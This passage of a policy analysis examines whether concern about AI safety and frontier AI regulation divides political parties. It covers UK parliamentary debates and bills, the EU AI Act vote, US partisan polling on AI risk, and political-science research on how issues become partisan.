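Members who support the campaign have also raised the issue in Parliament. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Commons debate on AI safety. According to the transcript published by Westminster Brief, he defined the subject as the possibility of AI directly harming or killing people, and warned that AI could end the human species. Many of the MPs who spoke after him used their three minutes for other matters, including sexual deepfakes, scams, biased training data and novelists' copyright.

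There were disagreements within parties as well as between them. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked her own government for a bill requiring frontier models to be evaluated before release. Mark Sewards, another Labour MP, wanted proportionate rules that left businesses room to experiment. The Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating "a wheel rather than regulating the car". Shortly afterwards, his party's spokeswoman called for an AI safety agency.

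Spencer, for the Conservatives, acknowledged that other members had spoken about existential risk. But he called it naive to think that hostile states would obey international rules on AI development, and said Britain had to build its own capabilities quickly. Many Republicans in Congress make much the same argument about China. Narayan replied for the government that its approach to AI law sought to balance growth and safety.

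On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He asked the government to recognise publicly that it could cause human extinction, to stop anyone developing it in Britain, and to seek an international ban. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare. The government had partly addressed his concerns three weeks earlier, when Narayan told the Commons in writing that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", though this fell well short of recognising an extinction threat.

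Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt led a second debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). He said he was no Luddite, and urged his own party's government to build safeguards into the development of superintelligence and seek an international agreement. Fairfax, the Conservative, took a more radical position than Hunt by calling for a ban rather than conditions.

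In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, national security or critical infrastructure on a large scale. According to lgonza and the co-author, eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs sponsored it with him. They included McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Sir Desmond Swayne, from the Conservative right. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says ControlAI worked on the proposal with Sobel. Seven months later the government chose the same bill for its own clause, which covers inspecting AI companies rather than emergency shutdowns.

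Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. He had already told Labour members, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), that an AI bill should make it illegal to pursue superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that ControlAI drafted the new bill. It would:

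- ban AI systems capable of seriously damaging national security by displacing or getting around the people in authority
- monitor and restrict work that leads towards such systems
- create criminal offences, with possible prison sentences
- require the government to seek a worldwide ban

Much of Sobel's speech was about national security. He said "Colleagues, we need to take back control", borrowing the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. Most Labour MPs had opposed that campaign, but sovereignty is a useful argument for someone who needs Conservative support.

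More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill within days. They included 15 former ministers and came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. The government was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, so MPs can back one knowing it will probably never take effect.

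*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is better evidence of what mainstream backbenchers would accept. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The report identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, to check companies' safety claims independently and to stop a release. It recommended that developers have a legal duty to prevent harm. Less than three weeks after the report came out, Reynolds, whose department the committee oversees, rejected compulsory testing. This put the government at odds with a committee on which its own party had a majority.

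### The European Parliament

The European Union already has binding rules on frontier AI in the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members sit in cross-national political groups, and the vote total limits how far those groups can have divided. The centre-right European People's Party, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew group and the Greens together held about 490 of the 705 seats. Even if all their members voted yes, about 30 more yes votes must have come from the groups further right, the Left group or members outside any group. Only 95 members voted no or abstained, fewer than belonged to either of the two largest groups, so neither group can have rejected the Act as a bloc.

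The EU's AI Act drew much broader support than US federal AI legislation has, but the vote covered far more than catastrophic risk. Most of the Act deals with ordinary uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Its rules for frontier developers require testing and incident reports. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

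When the groups did divide along left-right lines, policing was one of the main reasons. In June 2023 the European People's Party proposed letting police use live facial recognition in some serious cases, but a majority drawn largely from the groups to its left voted the proposal down. American state legislators also divided much more over AI in policing than over AI's risks in general.

The sharpest dispute over frontier models was between national governments and the European Parliament. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations on the most general models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. National industrial interests explain this alliance better than ideology does. France had a centrist government, Germany a coalition led by social democrats, and Italy a government of the right. But France and Germany each had a promising AI company,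 Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that strict rules might have held back.

A left-right division has been easier to see since the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025. The European People's Party welcomed simpler rules for business, whereas the Socialists and the Greens warned against weakening protections. But the main delay was to rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, and the duties on frontier developers had already begun to apply in August. The argument is therefore mostly about the cost of regulation, and we can't infer from it how worried each group is about losing control of AI.

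### Is the American pattern found elsewhere?

Conservatives in Britain and the European Parliament are usually warier of regulating AI companies than social democrats and greens are, just as Republicans are usually warier than Democrats. The difference was clear in Britain's 2024 manifestos and in the December 2025 debate. MPs' private doubts were less partisan. In a 2023 poll, hardly any Conservative or Labour MPs trusted existing regulators to handle AI.

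There is much less sign abroad of one party's leaders publicly dismissing the danger. Trump has called the issue a hoax, but in Britain a Conservative prime minister put AI safety on the international agenda and a Labour one now talks of a "dangerous tipping point". The nearest thing to a dismissal from a British minister came from the left. In autumn 2026 Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" at Westminster, although he wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

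The two countries' proposed superintelligence bans also have different supporters. The American bill's leading sponsors are Bernie Sanders and a Democrat. A Labour MP introduced the British bill, but Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, signed the letter supporting it, as did McDonnell. British Conservatives can still say that superintelligence should be illegal without contradicting their leader, who has not called the danger imaginary.

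## Are the parties' voters divided, and do people overestimate the division?

Many American voters in both parties worry about AI, and in 2025 Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried. Democrats are much more likely to want stronger regulation, though hardly any Republicans think regulation has gone too far. Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that the two parties' voters may now be diverging on whether AI is moving too fast. Political scientists have good evidence that people overestimate party differences in general, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do so on AI.

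### Concern about AI since 2021

The longest-running comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, based on *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). Each party includes independents who lean towards it. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from the Democratic figure and the national total.

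| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 45% | about −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats for several years. The gap closed because Democrats kept growing more worried after 2023 while Republicans grew less worried. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from October 2025, when 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society.

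Neither question mentions catastrophic risk. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" about AI in daily life may be thinking of a chatbot that replaced them at work. Concern about jobs is widespread. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

The parties' levels of concern converged, but Republicans and Democrats still differed in how far they trusted the government to regulate AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats evidently did not object to governments regulating AI in general, but many did not trust the US government, which Donald Trump had led for two months.

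By February 2026, 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, up from 62% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Low confidence doesn't mean opposition to regulation, just as it didn't among the British MPs who doubted their regulators.

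### Polls from summer and autumn 2026

More recent polls cover extinction, the speed of development and regulation. YouGov (2026) asked about speed in late May for *The Economist*. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation in June and July, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The news outlet Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September, soon after the Anthropic researchers' warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the survey's party figures, which compare people who voted for Kamala Harris and for Trump in 2024. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled adults shortly before 8 October. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that poll.

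None of these organisations has an obvious financial stake in AI regulation. Another poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, but its one-page results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), does not name who paid for it.

| Answer | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
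| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| AI is now advanced enough that development should pause | September | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| I prioritise safety over innovation in AI | September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
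| AI is developing too fast | October | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

Majorities of both Harris and Trump voters saw a real possibility that AI could wipe out humanity. The 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that it could were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. Landymore concludes that Americans largely agree about the threat but are split on how to tackle it. The party figures support this only weakly. Trump voters were 10 points less likely than Harris voters to see the danger and 14 points less likely to want a pause, and the four-point difference between those gaps could easily be chance.

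Many people who saw AI as dangerous did not want its development to stop. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's explanation that many respondents, particularly Trump voters, also wanted to keep the American lead over China and other countries.

The number of Americans who seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In YouGov's poll, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50% disagreed. Four months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The September warnings may explain part of the difference. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably disagree with YouGov's statement and still tell Quinnipiac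 that they were very concerned.

The answer options affect the results of policy questions too. Politico found 48% support for a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Some of the people who support a pause in a poll would probably accept a slowdown instead.

### Is the gap on speed growing?

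The gap between the parties' voters on whether AI is moving too fast appears to have grown from 5 points in June to about 25 in October. The national figure hardly changed (65% in YouGov's June poll and 64% in the October poll), so the parties seem to have moved in opposite directions, with Republicans moving further.

Between the two polls, Trump called the danger a hoax and argued against slowing down. We would expect the gap between the parties' voters to grow after a party cue, a signal from party leaders that tells voters which position belongs to their side. But the polls came from different organisations with different samples, which may also have classified independents differently. About one in eight people in YouGov's poll gave no opinion, whereas almost everyone in the October poll chose one of the three answers about speed. The apparent growth in the gap is only suggestive until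 one pollster repeats its own question.

In the October poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, also said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The parties differed more on other goals. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats gave more to the environment.

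### What voters want from regulation

Republican voters are less hostile to regulation than the 22-point gap in the Annenberg poll suggests. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Most Republicans who did not answer "too little" said "about the right amount" (31% of all Republicans). Only 9% of Republicans said "too much", compared with 8% of Democrats.

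This poll is also better than the small survey of state legislators for testing whether the parties differ more over regulation than over AI's effects. The same people answered both questions, and the sample included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. After allowing for the poll's weighting, the margin of error on each party gap is about 7 points, so the 5-point gap on AI's impact could be chance, but the 22-point gap on regulation is too large to be chance. The 17-point difference between the two gaps is also larger than chance would easily produce.

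Comparing the two questions is still a problem because answers about "the government" depend partly on who runs it. A question about a specific rule avoids this. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 86% of adults were in favour. If Republicans made up 30% of adults, just over half of them would support the requirement even if the 14% who were not in favour were all Republicans.

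Rasmussen Reports, a pollster with a reputation for favouring Republicans, asked likely voters in September whether the government needs to regulate AI or should "stay out of the way" and let the free market decide. Regulation was chosen by 64%, and the free market by 26%. The public summary of *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives no party figures, but reports that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. Rasmussen pays for its own polls and sells subscriptions to the detailed results.

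Other pollsters have found less sign that the public trusts one party more than the other on AI. In April, voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026). In July, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The October poll also found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Rasmussen's result could mean that the September warnings helped Democrats, but it could also be because Rasmussen polled likely voters rather than all adults.

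### Does support for AI follow the party in power?

The best evidence on the timing of the party change comes from a sociologist, Jason Jones, who has surveyed 11 Americans every day since 18 April 2024. An automated system picks them at random from about 90,000 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys (Jones 2026, *Support for AI Development*). They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones scores the seven possible answers from −3 to 3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part.

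Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. It rose until about April 2025, then fell by almost a point a year. Democrats and Republicans changed at different rates, and from December 2024 onwards average support was higher among Republicans.

Trump and the Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress a month earlier. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the federal government. Trump did not take office until January, so if the election caused the change, voters were responding to who would soon be in charge rather than to anything the new administration had done.

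Jones presents this as a hypothesis and offers two others. Republicans may have liked AI more as it became more commercial, or Democrats may have liked it less as they came to associate it with Elon Musk. The exact month of the switch is also uncertain, because a month's sample has about 330 people, perhaps 130 from each party, and chance could move the difference between the parties by about 0.4 points. The pattern over the following year and a half is stronger evidence than the switch in December. The respondents also do not perfectly represent the country, and only about 5% were 65 or older.

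Other surveys give the hypothesis mixed support. Trust in the US government to regulate AI switched in the direction the hypothesis predicts. According to The Washington Times (2026), the two parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats had become far more negative by 2026.

Pew's series fits this explanation less well, because Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president, and by only 5 points over the next two years. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more likely cause of the earlier rise. Democrats also did not turn against federal involvement in AI once Trump was in office. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 54% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans. Democrats' general support for public spending on science seems to have outweighed their dislike of the president.

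So voters' attitudes probably depend partly on who holds power, but a single change of president isn't enough to tell how much. If Jones is right, Democrats should become more supportive relative to Republicans after a Democrat next wins the White House. A change in control of Congress alone is a weaker test, because the president stays the same. Jones plans to keep collecting data until at least June 2027.

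### Political values and AI in Britain

*How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) compares people by their political values. It uses British Social Attitudes, a long-running survey series that places people on two scales. One runs from left to right on economic questions. The other runs from libertarian to authoritarian and mostly covers attitudes to authority, tradition and punishment. A "libertarian" on this scale is a social liberal, who may accept regulation of business.

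Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Sippy and colleagues subtracted concern from benefit to get a score between −3 and 3, then compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. The right-wing third was more positive about seven of the eight uses. The difference was largest for deciding who is eligible for welfare (0.8 points) and for facial recognition by police (0.7). Authoritarians were also much more positive about both than libertarians. For large language models, the technology behind chatbots and the closest of the eight to frontier AI, the left and right differed by only 0.1 points.

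The left and right differed more on specific worries. On the left, 63% were concerned that police facial recognition could lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right. On large language models, 48% of the left and 37% of the right worried about job losses.

The differences were smaller when people chose from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI.

| Would make me more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
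|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that prohibit some uses and guide all uses | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Assurance that a government regulator has found the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

These differences are small, even though the comparison leaves out the middle third of the public. Three of the four remained statistically significant after Sippy and colleagues accounted for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills. Income and digital skills predicted people's answers better than political values did.

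The British results don't show how Labour and Conservative voters compare, because many people vote for a party without sharing its economic outlook. The survey also did not cover extinction or loss of control. But it suggests that a British politician who proposed AI laws would have little to fear from right-wing voters.

### Do people exaggerate the differences?

Americans tend to think the other party's voters are more extreme than they are. Levendusky and Malhotra (2016), in *(Mis)perceptions of Partisan Polarization in the American Public*, asked people for their own positions on several policy issues and for their guesses at the positions of typical Democratic and Republican voters. The guesses put the two parties' voters further apart than those voters' own answers did.

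Such errors can be large, and much larger in one party than the other. In a more recent experiment, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of answers from their average). They guessed that the typical Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24 standard deviations.

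Politicians also misjudge voters. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked what share of people in each politician's district supported certain policies, and compared the answers with estimates based on national polls and census data. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more. In an early version of the study, which covered same-sex marriage and universal health care, conservative politicians were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average.

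Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group, since Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators in those years. In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*, Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also overestimated how conservative voters were.

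No published study seems to have measured either kind of error for AI. A researcher could easily do so by adapting the questions in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), where participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then estimate how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. The new statement would be about frontier AI. If Democrats guessed that 30% of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, they would be imagining a party gap of 50 points, more than twice the real gap in the Annenberg poll.

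It's not obvious that people would greatly overestimate how divided the parties' voters are on AI risk. Those who hear Trump dismiss the danger might assume that his voters agree with him, but AI is a new issue, so many people may not yet have a fixed idea of what the other party's voters think.

Many Republicans see a difference between themselves and Trump. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 42% thought Trump put innovation first, so at least 15% must have given both answers. Only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure.

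Legislators' misjudgments could matter more than voters', because legislators decide which bills to support. If the pattern Broockman and Skovron found extends to AI, Republican legislators will overestimate how many of their voters oppose regulation. Legislators also hear often from AI companies, which could make the error worse. A Republican legislator might then vote against a safety bill for fear of the party's voters, though only 9% of them think there is already too much regulation.

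## Why do new technologies usually start without a party line, and what creates one?

New technologies usually reach legislatures before party leaders have any reason to disagree about them. A party line forms when leaders take opposing positions, organised groups support them, and members and voters follow. This can take 20 years or a few weeks, and with some technologies it never happens. Early state laws on AI show the first stage in detail, but we need older disputes, such as those over civil rights and climate change, to see how the process ends.

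### From no position to a party position

Suppose a state senator in 2019 has to vote on a bill about software that scores job interviews. She would know her party's position on a tax or abortion bill before reading it, but on this one she has very little to go on. Nobody has settled what the problem is, so one colleague calls the software a threat to privacy, another calls it racially biased, and a third thinks it saves employers time. Her party's leaders haven't signaled a position, and few lobbyists have visited her about the bill. Neither party has **issue ownership** either, which is the public's habit of trusting one party more on a subject, as Americans have often trusted Democrats more on health care.

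When neither party has taken a position on a new technology, a good witness or a request from a friend could decide a legislator's vote. That can change if a party leader takes a strong position, perhaps to please donors or to attack the other side's bill, and the other party's leaders reply. Companies and campaign groups find out which politicians are sympathetic and direct their money and effort to them. New candidates learn which answer helps them win a primary. Voters who care about the subject eventually notice, and some change their opinion or their party.

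### How civil rights and abortion divided the parties

The best-known account of this process is Carmines and Stimson's *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (1986). They use "issue evolution" for the rare case in which an issue lasts long enough, and stirs enough feeling, to change what the parties stand for. Most issues interest only specialists and the people directly affected.

Their example is racial desegregation. They scored members of Congress on roll-call votes about it from 1945 to 1980, then compared the results with national surveys. At the start, Republicans were more liberal on race than Democrats, many of whom were southern segregationists. By 1980, Democrats were the more liberal party on race.

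Senators divided by party on race before voters did. Liberal Democrats replaced several racially liberal northern Republicans in the 1958 elections, and the parties' Senate voting records began to shift the following year. Most voters hadn't noticed by 1960. In a survey that year asking which party was more likely to ensure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 56% saw no difference. Voters' opinions began to divide by party around 1963, about four years after the shift in the Senate.

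Carmines and Stimson argue that two things have to happen between the votes in Congress and the division among voters. People must see a difference between the parties, and they must care enough about it to like one party more or the other less. To measure the first, which they call clarity, they took the share of people who thought Democrats were more liberal on race and subtracted the share who thought Republicans were. For the second, they compared how racial liberals and racial conservatives felt about the two parties. The yearly changes in these measures fit a simple equation:

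change in feeling = 0.57 + 0.40 × change in clarity

Each extra 10 points of clarity went with about 4 extra points on the scale of feeling about the parties. With those feelings taken into account, the votes in Congress had no further detectable effect on how voters divided. That is what we would expect if the votes divided voters by changing how they felt about the parties.

The evidence is weaker than the equation makes it look. Carmines and Stimson had only 15 surveys covering 36 years, and they assumed that clarity and feeling did not change between elections. The civil rights movement could also have influenced politicians and voters separately, with politicians reacting sooner.

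Abortion is a better test of whether politicians lead or follow. For Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, the evidence was 176 roll calls in Congress between 1973 and 1994. The parties were only moderately divided in the 1970s, but by the end the party gap was 65 points. For most of that time, ordinary Republicans were slightly *more* in favour of abortion rights than ordinary Democrats. If members of Congress had been following their parties' voters, they would have moved in the opposite direction. (They may still have been following activists, who care more and vote in primaries.)

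Among the Americans most opposed to abortion, Democrats then went from leading Republicans by 35 points in 1972 to trailing by 18 in 1992, although the public's overall views on abortion hardly changed. Adams thinks many people changed their party rather than their minds, but no survey followed the same people long enough to prove it.

Almost no members of Congress switched sides on abortion, so the gap in Congress must have grown mainly because new members replaced old ones. Adams points out that even a small electoral advantage for members who fit their party would build up like interest in a savings account. Suppose two parties start with no gap, each election replaces a share t of their members at random, and the gap among newcomers is G. Then:

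gap after n elections = G × [1 − (1 − t)ⁿ]

If the two parties' newcomers differed by 40 points and 15% of members were replaced at each election, the parties would be 6 points apart after one election, 22 after five and 32 after ten. With elections every two years, the gap would keep growing over two decades without any member changing their mind.

It's not clear that AI risk could follow the same path. Adams notes that issue evolution needs an "easy" issue, meaning one on which people can form an opinion without expert knowledge. Most people can do that with abortion, but it is much harder to judge whether a company could keep control of its next model. However, people rely heavily on their party's leaders when an issue is new and complicated, according to research summarised in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020). AI risk may therefore never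 reorganise the parties as race did, but voters could still quickly adopt their leaders' positions on it, without holding them very firmly.

Many issues never get a steady party cue. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) developed 66 measures of American opinion on specific policies. When the parties regularly oppose each other, public opinion works like a thermostat, with people wanting less of a policy after the government provides more of it. But Coggins and colleagues also identified sets of issues that have stayed nonpartisan, where this pattern does not hold.

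### Four triggers in early AI laws

Jacobson and colleagues looked at how party conflict starts, before leaders have settled on positions. They identify four possible triggers:

- **Problem definition:** what legislators think the bill is meant to fix. "Nobody can see how this software works" is a new complaint, whereas "this software discriminates by race" revives an old party argument.
- **Policy tool:** what the bill makes people do. A duty to notify someone asks much less than a ban or an inspection.
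- **Stakeholders:** who turns up to support or oppose the bill. Academics may persuade both parties, but a fight between business groups and civil rights groups looks familiar to everyone.
- **Policy area:** whether the bill counts as a matter of policing, insurance, education or something else. Each area already has its own committees, lobbyists and party history.

AI fits into almost any policy area, so a bill's supporters have some choice about which area to place the bill in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping" (a policy subsystem is the set of people, ideas and habits that surrounds a subject such as policing). Someone who wants to restrict facial recognition, for example, can present it as a question about schools and privacy as well as crime. Subsystem shopping differs from the better-known tactic of venue shopping, in which campaigners choose the institution most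 likely to help them, such as a court instead of a legislature.

They tested these ideas on five laws in three states.

| Law | Main problem argued | Tool | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, pretrial risk scores | Racial bias, then secrecy | Public access to the documents behind the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
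| Illinois 2021, hiring | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Racial discrimination | Companies test themselves and report | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including racial bias | Pause on new purchases, then interim rules | Republicans split |

The Idaho bill, on software that judges use to decide whether to release defendants before trial, barely got out of committee. The state's criminal defence lawyers liked such software as a replacement for cash bail. Their representative, Mark Manweiler, called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsors then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, which opponents had also criticised as impractical. They kept the public's right to inspect the software, with no exception for trade secrets.

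It also helped that a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because the state had already got into trouble with similar software. The debate became less about bail and more about how government uses technology, an example of subsystem shopping.

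A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell candidates if AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. The bill met no real opposition. Two of the three witnesses who registered support at one hearing represented chambers of commerce, and a Republican, Representative Davidsmeyer, called it a "personal protection bill".

Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Representative Wheeler, also a Republican, defended this as "dipping our toe in the water", since it came with no fee, certificate or penalty. Some legislators still thought it placed an unacceptable burden on small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no. Both the problem and the tool had changed since 2019, so we can't tell which change lost those votes.

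The Colorado insurance bill faced organised opposition from the start. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major exemptions, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued over whether racial discrimination in insurance was a serious problem and whether the market could fix it, then voted along party lines.

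A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of Colorado's facial recognition bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. The police were not united against it, and an association of police chiefs wanted to pause new purchases until there were rules. The bill also covered schools, so it was not only about crime. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one.

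### Which trigger mattered most?

The Colorado votes are hard to explain by the type of regulation. The insurance law had companies test themselves, with no enforcement, yet the vote split entirely along party lines. The facial recognition law stopped public bodies from buying a product, and some Republicans still supported it. Soft governance often helps win Republican votes, but it isn't enough on its own and isn't always necessary.

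The position of business fits all five votes better. Republicans were most united against the bill that a whole industry opposed. They supported the Idaho and Illinois bills, which business groups backed, and split in Colorado, where only one trade association and one young company objected. Jacobson and colleagues make a related point about "disrupted industries", the established businesses that AI threatens. Idaho's bail insurers wanted regulation, and they were better organised than the software's sellers.

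This pattern comes from looking back at five votes, so it could easily be a coincidence. Republicans may also be more willing to restrict the government than to restrict businesses. The Idaho law and the 2022 Colorado law restricted the government's own use of AI, while the insurance law, which split the parties completely, regulated private companies. But this explanation fits less well, because the Illinois laws also regulated private companies and few Republicans opposed either of them.

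The choice of cases also limits what we can learn from them. State legislatures introduced roughly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and colleagues identified 19 enacted measures specifically about AI, most of which only promoted, studied or prepared for the technology. They then examined the ones that regulated it, apart from an Alabama law whose records were hard to get. This was reasonable, since enacted bills leave better records and they expected the parties to clash over regulation. But the study excludes any bill that party conflict killed. It can therefore show how supporters avoided or won party fights, but not how often such fights stopped AI bills from passing.

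All five laws also deal with narrow uses of software rather than frontier models. Catastrophic risk is a new kind of problem with little party history, which makes it easier for the parties to agree. But the obvious tools for reducing it, such as testing models and blocking their release, make agreement harder because they place heavy demands on companies and need a capable government agency.

### Is early agreement real?

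Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on weak AI measures may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down when someone proposes stronger measures. In Illinois, Democratic Representative Flowers worried that a notice requirement could give employers cover to use AI without addressing discrimination.

The survey of state legislators supports the warning, because more Republicans wanted to start regulating immediately than wanted formal rules. Climate policy is a more dramatic example. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could vote for that whether they wanted a stronger treaty or none at all, so the unanimous result was a poor guide to how they would divide over an actual limit on emissions.

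But the Illinois cases are weaker evidence for a pseudo-consensus than they first appear. Only a small group of Republicans opposed the stronger bill, so most of the agreement survived. That bill was still quite mild, though, and nobody knows how many of its supporters would have backed one with fines. Colorado's facial recognition law and New York's RAISE Act, which at least 33 Republicans supported, show that agreement across parties can extend to binding rules.

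A better test would put a weak bill and a strong bill to the same legislators. If support fell by about the same amount in both parties, the strong bill would just be less popular. If support collapsed in only one party, the two parties would have agreed on the weak bill mostly because it was weak.

### Covid-19 divided Congress within weeks

Parties divided slowly over civil rights and abortion, but Covid-19 shows that they can divide quickly. *Twitter posts reveal polarization in Congress on COVID-19* (Grabmeier, 2020) describes a study in which the political scientists Jon Green, Skyler Cranmer and colleagues collected all 30,887 tweets about Covid-19 that members of Congress sent between 17 January and 31 March 2020. They then trained an algorithm to predict each author's party from a tweet's text and date.

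The algorithm was right 76% of the time. Democrats wrote 64% of the tweets, so the algorithm made about a third fewer errors than always guessing "Democrat" would have. It did poorly in the first full week, when members of both parties were writing much the same things. The difference between the parties peaked in the week beginning 9 February, just over three weeks after the first tweet. It narrowed a little, then grew again in late March, when Congress was debating economic relief.

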